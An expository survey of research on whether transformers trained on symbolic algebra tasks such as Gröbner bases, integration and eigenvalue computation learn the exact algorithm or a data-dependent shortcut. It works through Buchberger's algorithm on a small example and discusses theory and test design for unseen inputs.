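# Whether transformers trained on symbolic algorithms learn the steps or a shortcut, and how tests on unseen inputs tell the difference

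## The algorithm, its steps, and what a network could learn instead

Computer algebra systems factor polynomials, integrate expressions and solve systems of equations exactly, using procedures that mathematicians have proved correct. Since 2020, researchers have trained neural networks to do some of these jobs from examples alone. Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026), in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, date the start of this work to Lample and Charton, who trained transformers to integrate expressions and solve differential equations. Such a network can score well on problems that resemble its training data, but the score does not show how it gets its answers. It may carry out the steps of the exact algorithm, follow some other correct procedure, or use a rule that works only because the training problems happen to have something in common.

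The question applies to networks that produce the answer themselves. According to Shafiq and colleagues, in most machine learning for computer algebra, a model instead chooses among options that an exact algorithm leaves open, such as the order of the variables, and the exact algorithm then computes the answer. A bad choice slows the computation but cannot make the answer wrong.

### Transformers and end-to-end training

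A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, or symbols from a fixed vocabulary, turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (*Transformer Explainer*, 2024). Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It compares each query with all the keys, turns the similarities into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the number of entries in each vector. *Large Language Models for Mathematicians* (2023) notes that only attention combines information from different tokens. The multilayer perceptron, a small network, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the transformer gives a probability for every token that could come next. In the simplest scheme,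 it adds the most likely token to the sequence and runs again until it produces a token that marks the end.

Polynomials fit this format easily. *HATSolver* (Malhou, Perret and Lauter, 2025) writes each term as one token for its coefficient followed by one token for the exponent of each variable. So x² + 3y becomes C1 E2 E0, a plus token, then C3 E0 E1. Similarly, 2xy + 1 becomes C2 E1 E1, a plus token, then C1 E0 E0.

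Researchers train the network on a large set of problems paired with their correct answers. *CALT* (Kera, Arakawa and Sato, 2025), a software library for experiments of this kind, describes the procedure. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer, averaged over the training pairs, and the computer repeatedly makes small adjustments to all the network's parameters to lower the loss. Training on pairs that include no intermediate steps is called end-to-end training. The loss then doesn't measure how the network arrived at its output.

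### Buchberger's algorithm on one example

A Gröbner basis is a rewritten form of a system of polynomials, with the same solutions and a structure that makes them easier to find. Bruno Buchberger gave an algorithm for computing one in his 1965 thesis. Winkler (2012), in *The notion of a Gröbner basis*, presents the algorithm as a generalisation of both Gaussian elimination for linear equations and Euclid's algorithm for greatest common divisors.

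Take f₁ = x² + 3y and f₂ = 2xy + 1, with rational coefficients. The algorithm depends on a term order, a fixed rule for which of two terms is larger. Here the order is lexicographic with x before y, so it compares the powers of x first and the powers of y only to break a tie. Under this order, x is larger than even y¹⁰⁰. The leading term of a polynomial is its largest term, so f₁ has leading term x² and f₂ has leading term 2xy.

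The S-polynomial of two polynomials is the combination that cancels their leading terms. The smallest product of powers that both x² and xy divide is x²y, so multiply f₁ by y, multiply f₂ by x/2, and subtract:

y·f₁ − (x/2)·f₂ = 3y² − x/2

The leading term of the result is −x/2, because any x outranks any power of y. (Under an order that went by total degree, 3y² would lead and the run would take a different course.)

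The algorithm then reduces the new polynomial. While any of its terms is a multiple of the leading term of a polynomial already in the set, the algorithm subtracts the multiple of that polynomial that cancels the term. Here no reduction is needed, because neither x nor y² is a multiple of x² or xy. The algorithm therefore adds the new polynomial to the set, scaled to have leading coefficient 1, as f₃ = x − 6y².

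The larger set has new pairs. The S-polynomial of f₂ and f₃ is ½·f₂ − y·f₃ = 6y³ + ½, which again does not reduce, and scaling it gives f₄ = y³ + 1/12. The S-polynomial of f₁ and f₃ is f₁ − x·f₃ = 6xy² + 3y, and subtracting 3y·f₂ leaves zero, so this pair adds nothing. The three pairs that involve f₄ also reduce to zero, and the loop stops. By Buchberger's theorem, a set is a Gröbner basis exactly when all its S-polynomials reduce to zero, so this set is now a Gröbner basis. The loop always ends, because no new leading term is a multiple of an earlier one, and a list of terms like that cannot be infinite.

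Two members of the final set are redundant. The leading terms of f₁ and f₂ are multiples of x, which f₃ already covers, so dropping them leaves

{x − 6y², y³ + 1/12}.

This is the reduced Gröbner basis, and every system has exactly one for a given term order. It is easy to solve because the second polynomial contains only y, and once y is known, the first gives x.

The defining property of a Gröbner basis is that reducing a given polynomial by it always leaves the same remainder. The set {f₁, f₂, f₃}, halfway through the run, did not have this property. Reducing 6xy² + 3y with f₂ gave zero, but subtracting 6y²·f₃ instead would have left 36y⁴ + 3y, and no leading term in the set divides either term. A program that chose f₃ would have added y⁴ + y/12 to the set, kept it while processing several more pairs, and removed it at the end as a multiple of f₄. It would have reached the same basis in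 more steps.

This freedom is a normal part of the algorithm. Winkler's version of the loop leaves the choice of pair open, and Shafiq and colleagues observe that the order of processing can change the length of the computation enormously without affecting its correctness. *Educational versions of Groebner basis algorithms*, part of the documentation for the free computer algebra system SageMath, compares two versions on a three-variable system. The original algorithm performs 15 reductions that end in zero, while an improved version, which screens out useless pairs in advance, performs only one such reduction. Both produce a Gröbner basis of the same system. So anyone who asks whether a network follows "the algorithm's steps" has to say which run of which version they mean. All versions of Buchberger's algorithm share a few basic operations, called primitives: finding a leading term, forming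 an S-polynomial, and doing one reduction step.

### The same steps over other fields

Many experiments on learned algebra use a finite field F_p, the numbers 0 to p − 1 with arithmetic modulo a prime p. Division still works in F_p. In F₇, for instance, ½ is 4, because 2 × 4 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7. The example gives the following results over several fields.

| Field | S-polynomial of f₁ and f₂ | S-polynomial of f₂ and f₃ | Reduced basis |
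|---|---|---|---|
| Rationals | −x/2 + 3y² | 6y³ + ½ | {x − 6y², y³ + 1/12} |
| F₇ | 3x + 3y² | 6y³ + 4 | {x + y², y³ + 3} |
| F₁₁ | 5x + 3y² | 6y³ + 6 | {x + 5y², y³ + 1} |
| F₃ | x | 2 | {1} |
| F₂ | not needed: f₂ is already 1 | not needed | {1} |

Over F₇ and F₁₁, the algorithm processes the same pairs in the same order as over the rationals, and only the coefficients differ. Over F₃, it forms the same two S-polynomials, but 3y² and 6y³ are zero, so the second is a constant. Over F₂, the term 2xy vanishes before the algorithm starts. A basis of {1} means that the system has no solutions, since it amounts to the equation 1 = 0.

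Abbott, Bigatti and Robbiano (2018), in *Ideals Modulo a Prime*, prove that for all but finitely many primes p, the basis modulo p is the rational basis with its coefficients reduced modulo p. The exceptions include the primes that divide a denominator in the rational basis. In this example the denominator is 12, so 2 and 3 are exceptions, and they turn out to be the only ones.

Software already exploits this regularity. *Groebner.jl* (Demin, 2026) describes a program built on F4, a faster relative of Buchberger's algorithm that does many reductions at once as row operations on a matrix. The program runs the full computation modulo one prime and records which rows reduce to zero, but not the coefficients. It then replays only the useful part of the computation modulo other primes. On one benchmark system, the replay takes 264 milliseconds, compared with 731 for a fresh run. The program also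 compares the terms of each polynomial with the record. A check like this would catch the missing y² over F₃, but Demin warns that the program's check can miss failures.

A transformer receives the example as tokens. The coefficients of f₁ and f₂ are 1, 2 and 3, so the input is the same string over F₇ and F₁₁. The correct outputs are each 15 tokens long, counting the separator between the polynomials, and differ in two tokens. A network that received no indication of the field could not get both right. If a network trained only on F₇ solved that field perfectly, its output would have the right terms for F₁₁ but two wrong coefficients. That output is correct under support accuracy, which checks only which terms are present, but wrong under exact accuracy, which requires the whole answer to be right.

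### Four things the trained network might hold

Malhou and colleagues, whose transformer computes Gröbner bases, leave to future work whether the network has learned to form S-polynomials and reduce them. There are at least four possibilities for what it learned, and the worked example is small enough to write each of them out. The example belongs to the family of systems x² + ay, bxy + c, where a, b and c are nonzero, and has a = 3, b = 2 and c = 1.

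The network might learn faithful execution, running the same primitives in the same order as a reference version of the algorithm. Its layers would then contain a state representing the first S-polynomial, then one for f₃, then one for the second S-polynomial. Some researchers train for this directly by using recorded intermediate states, known as hints, as extra targets.

The network might instead learn a different correct algorithm. It could solve the second equation for x, which gives x = −c/(by), and substitute that into the first. In the worked example, this gives 12y³ + 1 = 0 and then x = 6y², the same answer, without computing an S-polynomial.

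A third candidate is a shallow exact solution, meaning a procedure that is correct on every input up to a stated size but takes fewer sequential steps than the reference algorithm. For this family there is a closed formula:

{x − (ab/c)·y², y³ + c²/(ab²)}

A network could compute the two coefficients in parallel, with no loop. Over F₇ the family has only 6³ = 216 members, so even a complete lookup table would count as a loop-free solution, which is why the claim has to include the size. Loop-free solutions suit a transformer because it applies a fixed number of layers to each token. Buchberger's loop, in contrast, runs for as long as the problem needs, and in the worst case the amount of computation grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

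Finally, the network might learn a shortcut. If every system in the training data had c = 1, the rule {x − ab·y², y³ + 1/(ab²)} would give the right answer on all of them but would be wrong for the family as a whole. Kera, Ishihara and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Compute Gröbner Bases*, the first to train transformers on this task, suggested that on a restricted class of systems the model "may internally find some patterns useful for prediction". Such patterns could include both the closed formula, which is a theorem, and the c = 1 rule, which works only because of how the training data was sampled.

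All four candidates produce identical answers on training data with c = 1 and on any test set drawn the same way. A bigger test set doesn't help, because it still contains no systems with c = 2. Exact accuracy and the loss both depend only on the outputs for the problems being scored, so neither high accuracy on such a test nor good progress in training is evidence for one candidate over another.

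Setting c = 2 over F₇, while keeping a = 3 and b = 2, exposes the shortcut. Buchberger's algorithm, substitution and the closed formula all give the correct basis, {x + 4y², y³ + 5}, while the c = 1 rule still gives {x + y², y³ + 3}. A wrong answer alone would be weak evidence of the shortcut, since the network might not have been trained on the token C2 in that position. A wrong answer that exactly matches the suspected rule's output would be much stronger evidence. This family is small enough that a researcher could also test all 216 systems. A network that got every one right would have an exact solution for that size, whatever its form.

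Testing a network on larger inputs can rule out the shallow exact solution. The closed formula does not apply to the system x³ + ay, bxy + c, or to a system in three variables, but Buchberger's algorithm still works, as does substitution wherever one equation can be solved for a variable. If a network shows length generalisation, meaning it is correct on systems larger than any in its training data, then a formula limited to the training sizes cannot explain its success. Failure is harder to interpret, because a transformer that did execute one round of Buchberger's loop per layer would also run out of layers on large systems and fail.

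Buchberger's algorithm and substitution give the same output on every input when both run correctly, so no input can tell them apart. The evidence has to come from inside the network, most directly from a causal intervention, in which an experimenter changes an internal state and checks whether the output changes as the proposed mechanism predicts. In the Buchberger run over the rationals, f₄ comes from f₃, so changing the −6 in f₃ to −5 partway through should make the second polynomial y³ + 1/10. Substitution derives the first polynomial from the second, so the same change should leave y³ + 1/12 as it is, while changing 1/12 to 1/10 should turn x − 6y² into x − 5y². With the closed formula, neither change should affect the other polynomial.

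Finding the −6 inside the network would be weak evidence that it follows the algorithm's steps, because f₃ is part of the answer and any method must compute it before writing it down. Stronger evidence would be an intermediate polynomial that isn't in the answer, such as 6xy² + 3y, which Buchberger's algorithm forms and then reduces to zero.

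## Theory: which algorithms a transformer can represent and when training finds them

Mathematical proofs can rule some of these candidates in or out before anyone trains a network. They address three separate questions: whether any weights let a transformer of a given size compute the function, whether training finds such weights, and whether the solution it finds stays correct on inputs beyond the training range. A yes to one does not settle the others, and many of the results below address only one.

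### Layers and sequential steps

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can take in one pass. Each layer processes all positions at once, so a result computed at one position in layer 5 cannot reach other positions before layer 6. Buchberger's algorithm has dependent steps, such as the one from f₃ to f₄ in the worked example, and larger systems produce longer chains.

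A cleverer method might avoid the chain, but complexity theory suggests a limit that applies to any method. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their size grows only polynomially with the input. The circuits may use threshold gates, which test whether enough of their inputs are 1. *Let Me Think!* (2025) reviews proofs that transformers with fixed depth and limited numerical precision compute only functions in TC⁰. Researchers commonly conjecture that TC⁰ does not include deciding whether a path connects two points of a graph. If so, no such transformer can decide this in a single pass for graphs of every size.

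The limit also applies to computing Gröbner bases, because graph connectivity can be written as a system of polynomial equations. To test whether points s and t are connected, each point u of the graph gets a variable x_u, and each edge between u and v gives the polynomial x_u − x_v. The system also includes x_s and x_t − 1. Setting all these polynomials to zero makes the values equal at both ends of every edge, 0 at s and 1 at t. If a path joins s and t, this is impossible and the reduced basis is {1}. Otherwise the system has a solution and the reduced basis is not {1}. So a network that computed Gröbner bases for systems of every size could also decide connectivity. The argument works over any field and uses only linear polynomials, but it needs the number of variables to grow, so it doesn't establish a limit for systems in two or three variables.

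It also does not rule out exact solutions up to a given size. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that some transformer with d layers solves connectivity on every graph with at most 2^((d−20)/2) points. Forty layers are enough for 1,024 points, and every two additional layers double the limit.

Writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer do more steps in sequence, because it runs all its layers again for every token it writes and so can do a step per token. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a fixed-depth transformer with T written steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. That covers Buchberger's algorithm, as long as T is large enough for the whole run. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but gives no method for finding them.

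### Many steps in few layers

A finite automaton is a machine with a finite set of states. At each step t, it reads a symbol σ_t and updates its state by the rule q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t). Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can reproduce T steps of any finite automaton with a number of layers proportional to log T.

One small piece of polynomial algebra is an automaton of this kind. Take a polynomial in one variable over F₇ and reduce it by x − 3. Each reduction step cancels the leading term and adds three times its coefficient to the next coefficient down. All that the procedure has to carry forward is the current leading coefficient q, which has seven possible values. Reading the next coefficient c replaces q with 3q + c. For

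2x⁷ + 5x⁶ + x⁵ + 4x³ + 3x² + 3x + 4

the coefficients are 2, 5, 1, 0, 4, 3, 3, 4. Starting from 0, q runs through 2, 4, 6, 4, 2, 2, 2, 3, so the remainder is 3.

The faster method combines the update rules before computing any of the states. Reading 2 and then 5 turns q into 3(3q + 2) + 5, which is 2q + 4 modulo 7. The network can do this for every pair of neighbouring coefficients at the same time, then combine the resulting rules in pairs, and so on.

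| Round | Rules after the round |
|---|---|
| Start | 3q+2, 3q+5, 3q+1, 3q, 3q+4, 3q+3, 3q+3, 3q+4 |
| 1 | 2q+4, 2q+3, 2q+1, 2q+6 |
| 2 | 4q+4, 4q+1 |
| 3 | 2q+3 |

Putting q = 0 into the last rule gives 3, the right remainder. This took three rounds instead of eight updates, and 1,024 coefficients would need only ten rounds. The solution is exact and shallow, but the number of layers limits how many coefficients it can handle. Liu and colleagues call it a "shortcut" only because its depth grows more slowly than the number of steps. It does not depend on any peculiarity of the training data. It also produces different intermediate results inside the network, since the rule 4q + 1, which covers the last four coefficients, never appears in a step-by-step reduction.

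This automaton needs even less depth. The remainder equals the polynomial's value at x = 3, so a network can multiply each coefficient by the matching power of 3 and add the products modulo 7. The powers cycle through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 modulo 7. Liu and colleagues prove that a depth independent of T is enough for every "solvable" automaton, roughly one that breaks down into counters and resettable memory cells. A fixed depth is not enough for the others, such as tracking five objects through an arbitrary series of reorderings, unless TC⁰ equals the seemingly larger class NC¹, which most complexity theorists doubt.

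The theorem requires a finite set of states, but polynomial algorithms can have very many states or infinitely many. Reduction by a polynomial of degree 4 over F₇ stores four coefficients, so it has 7⁴ = 2,401 states, and the width of the general construction grows with the square of that number. A construction that used the linearity of the updates could be far smaller. Over the rationals, the same reduction has infinitely many states. The theorem does not cover the loop in Buchberger's algorithm, because the loop must store the whole current set of polynomials, which grows as it runs.

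Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 100 symbols and got above 99% accuracy on new sequences for every finite automaton they tried, counting the best of 20 runs. They used at most a million training sequences, too few for memorisation to explain this accuracy. But on parity, the task of tracking whether the number of 1s so far is even, accuracy fell when the share of 1s moved away from the one half used in training. It also fell on longer sequences. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a state symbol by symbol, kept perfect accuracy in both tests.

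The suggested explanation is that the transformer counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is even, so rare counts leave gaps in the lookup. The F₇ example has the same weakness. With eight coefficients, the weighted total can be anything up to 150, but most random polynomials give totals between 35 and 115. A network trained on random polynomials would have almost no practice with a total of 150, which occurs when every coefficient is 6. Liu and colleagues write that "partially-learned computational shortcuts can be statistical shortcuts". An exact method that the network has only partly learned fails outside the training distribution, just as a bad rule does.

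### Predicting which tasks generalise to longer inputs

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, tried to predict such failures from the task alone. They started from RASP, a programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer, and kept only the operations that looked easy to learn. Their version, RASP-L, has no loops and uses only small integers. Its programs can compare positions or move by one position, but cannot do other arithmetic on positions.

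Their conjecture gives three conditions under which a transformer that has nearly mastered its training data is likely to generalise to longer inputs. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length. A short RASP-L program must exist for the task. The training data must be diverse enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on other inputs. The diversity condition is meant to exclude programs like the c = 1 rule from the worked example.

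Sorting has a one-line RASP-L program, so the conjecture predicts that transformers will generalise to longer sequences. Networks trained on sequences with a maximum length of at least 35 items sorted 50 items well. Parity has no known RASP-L program, because it needs either a running state or a sum of unlimited size, and networks did no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than any in training. On a counting task, networks otherwise generalised well but failed to generalise when all the training sequences had the same length. Zhou and colleagues claim only to predict the networks' behaviour, not that the trained weights resemble the program.

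The conjecture relied on RASP-L, which nobody had defined precisely enough to prove that a task has no program in it. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* with C-RASP, a language whose programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. They also studied an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner takes the transformers that match the target on every input up to length n/2 and picks one that is close to the simplest, under a penalty on depth, precision and the size of the weights. They proved that if the task has a C-RASP program, then once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on every input up to length n.

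The guarantee covers copying a string of distinct symbols, because the network only has to find the symbol it wrote last in the input and output the one that followed it. It does not cover copying a string with repeated symbols. The proof cuts the sequence in half and shows that a network of the permitted kind can pass only about log N bits of information from the first N symbols to the rest, whereas copying needs a number of bits proportional to N. Experiments with trained networks agreed with this analysis. Huang and colleagues also tested 17 languages that finite automata recognise, training on lengths up to 50 and testing on 101 to 150. The networks generalised on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found C-RASP programs and failed on the four for which they had proved that none exist.

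That is a good record, but the guarantee assumes perfect knowledge of all shorter inputs and a perfect search, whereas real training uses a sample of those inputs and gradient descent. The guarantee also gives no usable figure for how large n must be.

The copying result matters for Gröbner bases because a single polynomial with leading coefficient 1 is its own reduced basis, so any network that computes bases must at least be able to copy polynomials. When a format writes one exponent token per variable, tokens such as E0 and E1 recur often, so the task is copying with repeats. The same count of bits then rules out a C-RASP program as the number of variables grows. A program may still exist for polynomials in one variable if the vocabulary has a token for every exponent, because each exponent then appears only once and can mark its place. These predictions for polynomials are inferred from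 the theorem, and the C-RASP experiments did not test them, since they used formal languages, copying and similar tasks.

By 2026, researchers had made the theory more precise and corrected it in response to an apparent counterexample. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gave a procedure that decides, for any language a finite automaton recognises, whether C-RASP can express it. It explains why transformers behave very differently on strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa than on strings built from ab and aabb.

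Parity restricted to strings with at most k 1s has a C-RASP program for every k, yet transformers fail to generalise on it at k = 50. They easily learn to check whether a string has more than k 1s. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute this difference to program size in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*. The restricted parity program lists every allowed even number, so its size grows with k, while the size of the program for the more-than-k check grows with log k. The paper's upper bound on the number of training examples grows exponentially with program size. This is consistent with the failure on restricted parity but doesn't prove that it must happen. For C-RASP as a whole, no computable bound exists on how long the training inputs must be.

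This matters for algebra because some program exists for any polynomial task of limited size. For the worked family, a program could list all 216 systems with their answers. The size of the smallest program is therefore what matters, and none of these works estimates it for Buchberger's algorithm.

Written steps help less here than the earlier theorem suggests. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) applies the idealised learner to networks that write out their steps. With a fixed vocabulary, generalisation to longer traces is still guaranteed only for tasks inside TC⁰. The obstacles are copying, and looking up the latest value of something that has changed several times. The paper's remedy is to give each memory cell its own "signpost" token and record changes of value instead of values. If the supply of signposts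 grows with the problem, the guarantee extends to any Turing machine, and so in principle to Buchberger's algorithm. A trace of that algorithm constantly copies polynomials and looks up earlier ones. Labels such as f₃ and f₄ might serve as signposts, but only if the vocabulary has enough of them for the longest run.

Another way around the limit is to change the architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) repeats the same block of layers as many times as the problem needs, and improves generalisation on tasks such as copying, parity and addition.

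### When training provably finds the steps

The idealised learner leaves out the training process, which *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses for reinforcement learning. The network writes some steps and an answer, and training makes the rewarded outputs more likely. Here the reward depends only on the final answer. The input lists the links of two separate chains with n points each, plus a starting point, and the network must name the last point of the starting point's chain. A fixed-depth transformer cannot do this for every n without writing intermediate steps, again assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. With written steps, it can follow the chain directly to its end or move back and forth along it until it gets there, and both earn the same reward.

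Training finds the direct walk if a fixed share of the examples start within a constant distance of the end. Training time grows with n², and the trained network takes correct steps from any starting point, even much further from the end than the easy examples. If every example starts at least some fixed fraction of n from the end, the network's behaviour barely changes, even after training for a time exponential in n.

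The proof makes strong assumptions. The transformer has a single layer with no softmax, only its attention weights change, and training follows exact average gradients. The network must also start out somewhat more likely to step forwards than backwards. Ran-Milo and colleagues report the same pattern in experiments that drop most of these simplifications. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general language model, on systems of arithmetic equations that define variables in terms of one another. Training on only the hardest level gave 52.9% accuracy at that level, while training on an even mixture of all 15 levels gave 96.2%. A mixture of the ten easiest levels gave 91.6% at the hardest level, although it contained no problems that hard.

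For polynomial systems, the condition on the data is easy to meet because a researcher can include systems that need only one or two S-polynomials. The rest has not been proved for these systems. A chain has exactly one correct next step, which is already in the input, whereas Buchberger's algorithm has to compute each new polynomial, and there are often several correct choices for the next step. The arithmetic equations are closer to algebra, but solving them is more like substituting known values into a solved system at the end than computing the basis.

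Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that, however a model is trained, it generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes a representation "structurally equivalent" to the mechanism that generated the data. Their main example is a multilayer perceptron with piecewise-linear units, whose output can only be made of straight segments. They trained one on x² between −1 and 4, and its error was zero only at isolated points and reached 0.27 elsewhere. Beyond the training range, such a network continues in a straight line while x² curves away.

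This argument does not apply to coefficients in a finite field. Multiplication in F₇ has 49 cases, and a piecewise-linear network can get all 49 right once its output is rounded to a token. The argument does apply to quantities without an upper limit, such as exponents or the weighted total in the remainder example. The criterion of structural equivalence is also ambiguous for exact algebra, where several procedures compute the same function. If a researcher builds the training pairs backwards, by choosing a basis and transforming it into a harder system, the mechanism that generated the data isn't Buchberger's algorithm. Rocha and colleagues explain structural equivalence as computing the intended relation instead of approximating it. Buchberger's algorithm and substitution both meet that definition, so the criterion separates exact procedures from close approximations but cannot show which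 exact procedure a network uses.

The strongest guarantees of exactness come from networks that are not transformers and are trained on much more than answers. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) train small recurrent controllers that read and write one cell of an unlimited grid at a time. The training data records everything that an expert program reads, writes and does, but not its internal state. Controllers trained on 25 traces of binary additions, with at most three digits per number, learned to add 5,000-digit numbers. Papazov and colleagues then extracted finite machines from trained controllers and proved them correct at every length. Their proof for the networks themselves assumes that the internal states never drift too far, which they supported with experiments.

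They justify the richer data with E. M. Gold's 1967 theorem that no learner can identify every computable function from input-output examples alone. The theorem concerns the class of all computable functions, so it does not rule out learning to compute Gröbner bases from solved systems. A controller with an unlimited grid can in principle run Buchberger's algorithm, but the experiments cover only addition, multiplication and the simulation of Turing machines. One of the extracted machines provably simulates any binary Turing machine, so it could run Buchberger's algorithm if someone supplied the program, but it would be executing a given algorithm rather than inferring one from examples.

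Even training on complete traces does not guarantee the right algorithm. Papazov and colleagues built a controller by hand that matches the expert on every binary addition of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. It needs 14 states, while the expert needs 11. Larger trained controllers could have represented this false solution but usually did not learn it, and the reason is unknown. Tests on longer additions would expose this controller's error, but Papazov and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can take two such machines and compute a test length at which agreement guarantees agreement on all inputs.

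## How a test on unseen inputs is designed

For an exact algorithm, "out of distribution" (OOD) describes only how the test inputs relate to the training inputs. The task stays the same. Every system of polynomials, however unusual, has exactly one reduced Gröbner basis for a given term order, whereas a photograph of an unusual animal may have no agreed label. Someone running Buchberger's algorithm by hand on OOD inputs would notice at most a change in the amount of work.

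Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, distinguish two kinds of shift. In a density shift, the test draws on the same inputs as training but with different frequencies. In a support shift, the test inputs could never have occurred in training. For the earlier family x² + ay, bxy + c, testing on c = 2 is a support shift if training used only c = 1, and a density shift if one training system in a thousand had c = 2. A report that a network "generalised out of distribution" is hard to interpret unless it states what changed between training and testing.

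### What a test can change

| Property changed | What success would show | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient range | The arithmetic works on new numbers | A partial table of sums and products, or untrained number tokens |
| Which terms appear | The network finds leading terms by comparing exponents | It relies on familiar combinations of terms |
| Degree | Comparing and subtracting exponents works for larger exponents | Untrained exponent tokens, or too many steps |
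| Number of variables or polynomials | Comparisons extend to longer lists of exponents, and S-polynomials to new pairs | A fault in almost any primitive, or untrained positions |
| Number of reduction steps | The network can repeat a step | Too few layers, even if each single step is right |
| Variable names and term order | The network uses the order stated in the input | It ties each name to a fixed role |
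| Generating procedure | The network does not depend on one generator's regularities | A shortcut, or some other property that changed along with the generator |
| Field | The steps do not depend on one table of arithmetic | Missing arithmetic for the new field, even if the terms are right |

The term order only belongs on this list if the input states it. Otherwise no network could know which answer the test wants.

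These properties tend to change together. Raising the degree usually adds reduction steps and lengthens the answer, so a failure at high degree doesn't show which primitive failed. A better test changes one property and holds the rest fixed. In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) did this with Lample and Charton's integration transformer. They changed only the constants in simple problems, staying within the range that training covered well. The network's top answer was always right for k₁x and k₁ ln(k₂x), but wrong for 28% of problems of the form k₁ cos(k₂x). It integrated 26x⁴² correctly but not 88x⁴², so it had apparently learned to divide by 2, as k₁x requires, but not, in general, to divide by 43.

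Another test added together problems that the network had already solved one at a time. The network failed on 15% of sums of two problems and 79% of sums of four, even though the sums stayed within the range of lengths used in training. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, a rule as basic to integration as the reduction step is to Buchberger's algorithm. A network that applied this rule would not fail so often.

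A wrong output can also come from the search for likely outputs rather than from the network. The integration network uses beam search, which keeps several partial answers and may drop the right one. Welleck and colleagues found that in 91.6% of the failures on one validation set, the network gave its wrong top answer a higher probability than the correct answer, so a perfect search would not have helped.

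A change of scale can be enough to make a network fail. Doubling every entry of a matrix doubles its eigenvalues, the numbers by which it stretches certain directions, so an exact method should work equally well at any scale. In *Linear algebra with transformers* (2021), Charton trained a transformer to find the eigenvalues of symmetric matrices with entries between −10 and 10, counting answers within 2% as correct. It got 96% right when the spread of the entries was between 0.6 and 1 times the training spread. Accuracy was 26% at 1.1 times the training spread, 2% at 1.3 times, and zero at 0.2 times. Untrained input tokens cannot explain the failure at 0.2 times, because all those entries lie between −2 and 2, and numbers of that size were common in training, though not in every position at once.

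### Patterns left by the generator

Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, needed millions of functions paired with their integrals. Their forward generator drew a random function and had the computer algebra system SymPy integrate it. Their backward generator drew the answer and differentiated it to get the problem, which is much easier than integrating. A third generator used integration by parts. All the pairs are correct, but forward problems averaged 19 tokens and their answers 50, while backward problems averaged 70 tokens and their answers 21.

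| Training data | Accuracy on forward problems | Accuracy on backward problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% |

Lample and Charton suggest that the network trained on backward data learned that integration tends to shorten expressions. It failed on simple functions such as x⁵ sin x, whose integral has six terms. No rule of integration makes answers shorter, so this pattern comes from how the training data was generated.

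Training on all three kinds of data removed the gap. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) points out that the network may have learned both sets of patterns from the mixture. Testing again on the same sets can't settle this, because both are now in distribution. Settling it requires problems from an independent source, and Shafiq and colleagues suggest the more than 72,000 written for RUBI, a rule-based integration system. Their survey also cites a critique by Ernest Davis, who noticed that the data omitted problems about as long as their answers. There is some evidence on the other side, since the network trained only on forward data integrated some functions that SymPy could not, so it was not confined to what its generator could do.

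The matrix experiments show the same dependence on data. Matrices with independent random entries, the default choice, have eigenvalues that follow a semicircle-shaped distribution. Charton (2022), in *What is my math transformer doing?*, trained networks on seven eigenvalue distributions and tested each network on all seven. The network trained on the semicircle distribution scored 100% on that distribution, 34 to 39% on three others centred on zero, and at most 5% on matrices with only positive eigenvalues. A network trained on the Laplace distribution, which has long tails, scored 100% on all seven. So a network can fail to transfer because of its training data, even when its architecture can learn the task.

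Long tails do not help by supplying extreme cases, at least for matrix inversion. The extreme cases there are matrices with a large ratio between their largest and smallest eigenvalues. Charton found that networks trained on the distribution with the mildest ratios generalised about as well as the others.

He also argues that the Laplace result rules out interpolation between memorised examples, since only 0.4% of the 8 × 8 training matrices had no negative eigenvalues. But that is still about 140,000 of the 36 million matrices, and the answers only had to be close to the true values. The result therefore excludes a plain lookup but not a good smooth approximation. Exact algebra provides a stricter test, because a coefficient in F₇ is either right or wrong.

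### Lopsided answers and near-copies

Cylindrical algebraic decomposition is an algorithm that divides space into regions where each polynomial in a given set keeps the same sign. Its running time depends heavily on the order in which it handles the variables. Three variables can be ordered in six ways, so a classifier that guesses at random picks the fastest order about 17% of the time.

Hester, Hitaj and colleagues (2023) examined a standard dataset of 6,895 systems, most of them from a theorem prover, in *Revisiting Variable Ordering for Real Quantifier Elimination using Machine Learning*. One variable order was the fastest for 2,657 systems and another for only 580. They then renamed the variables in every possible way, which changes the best order in a known way and so needs no new computation. Classifiers trained on the original data scored 53 to 59% on ordinary test items but only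 29 to 34% on the renamed set, because they had partly learned which name usually comes first. Classifiers trained on renamed data scored 50 to 57% on renamed test items.

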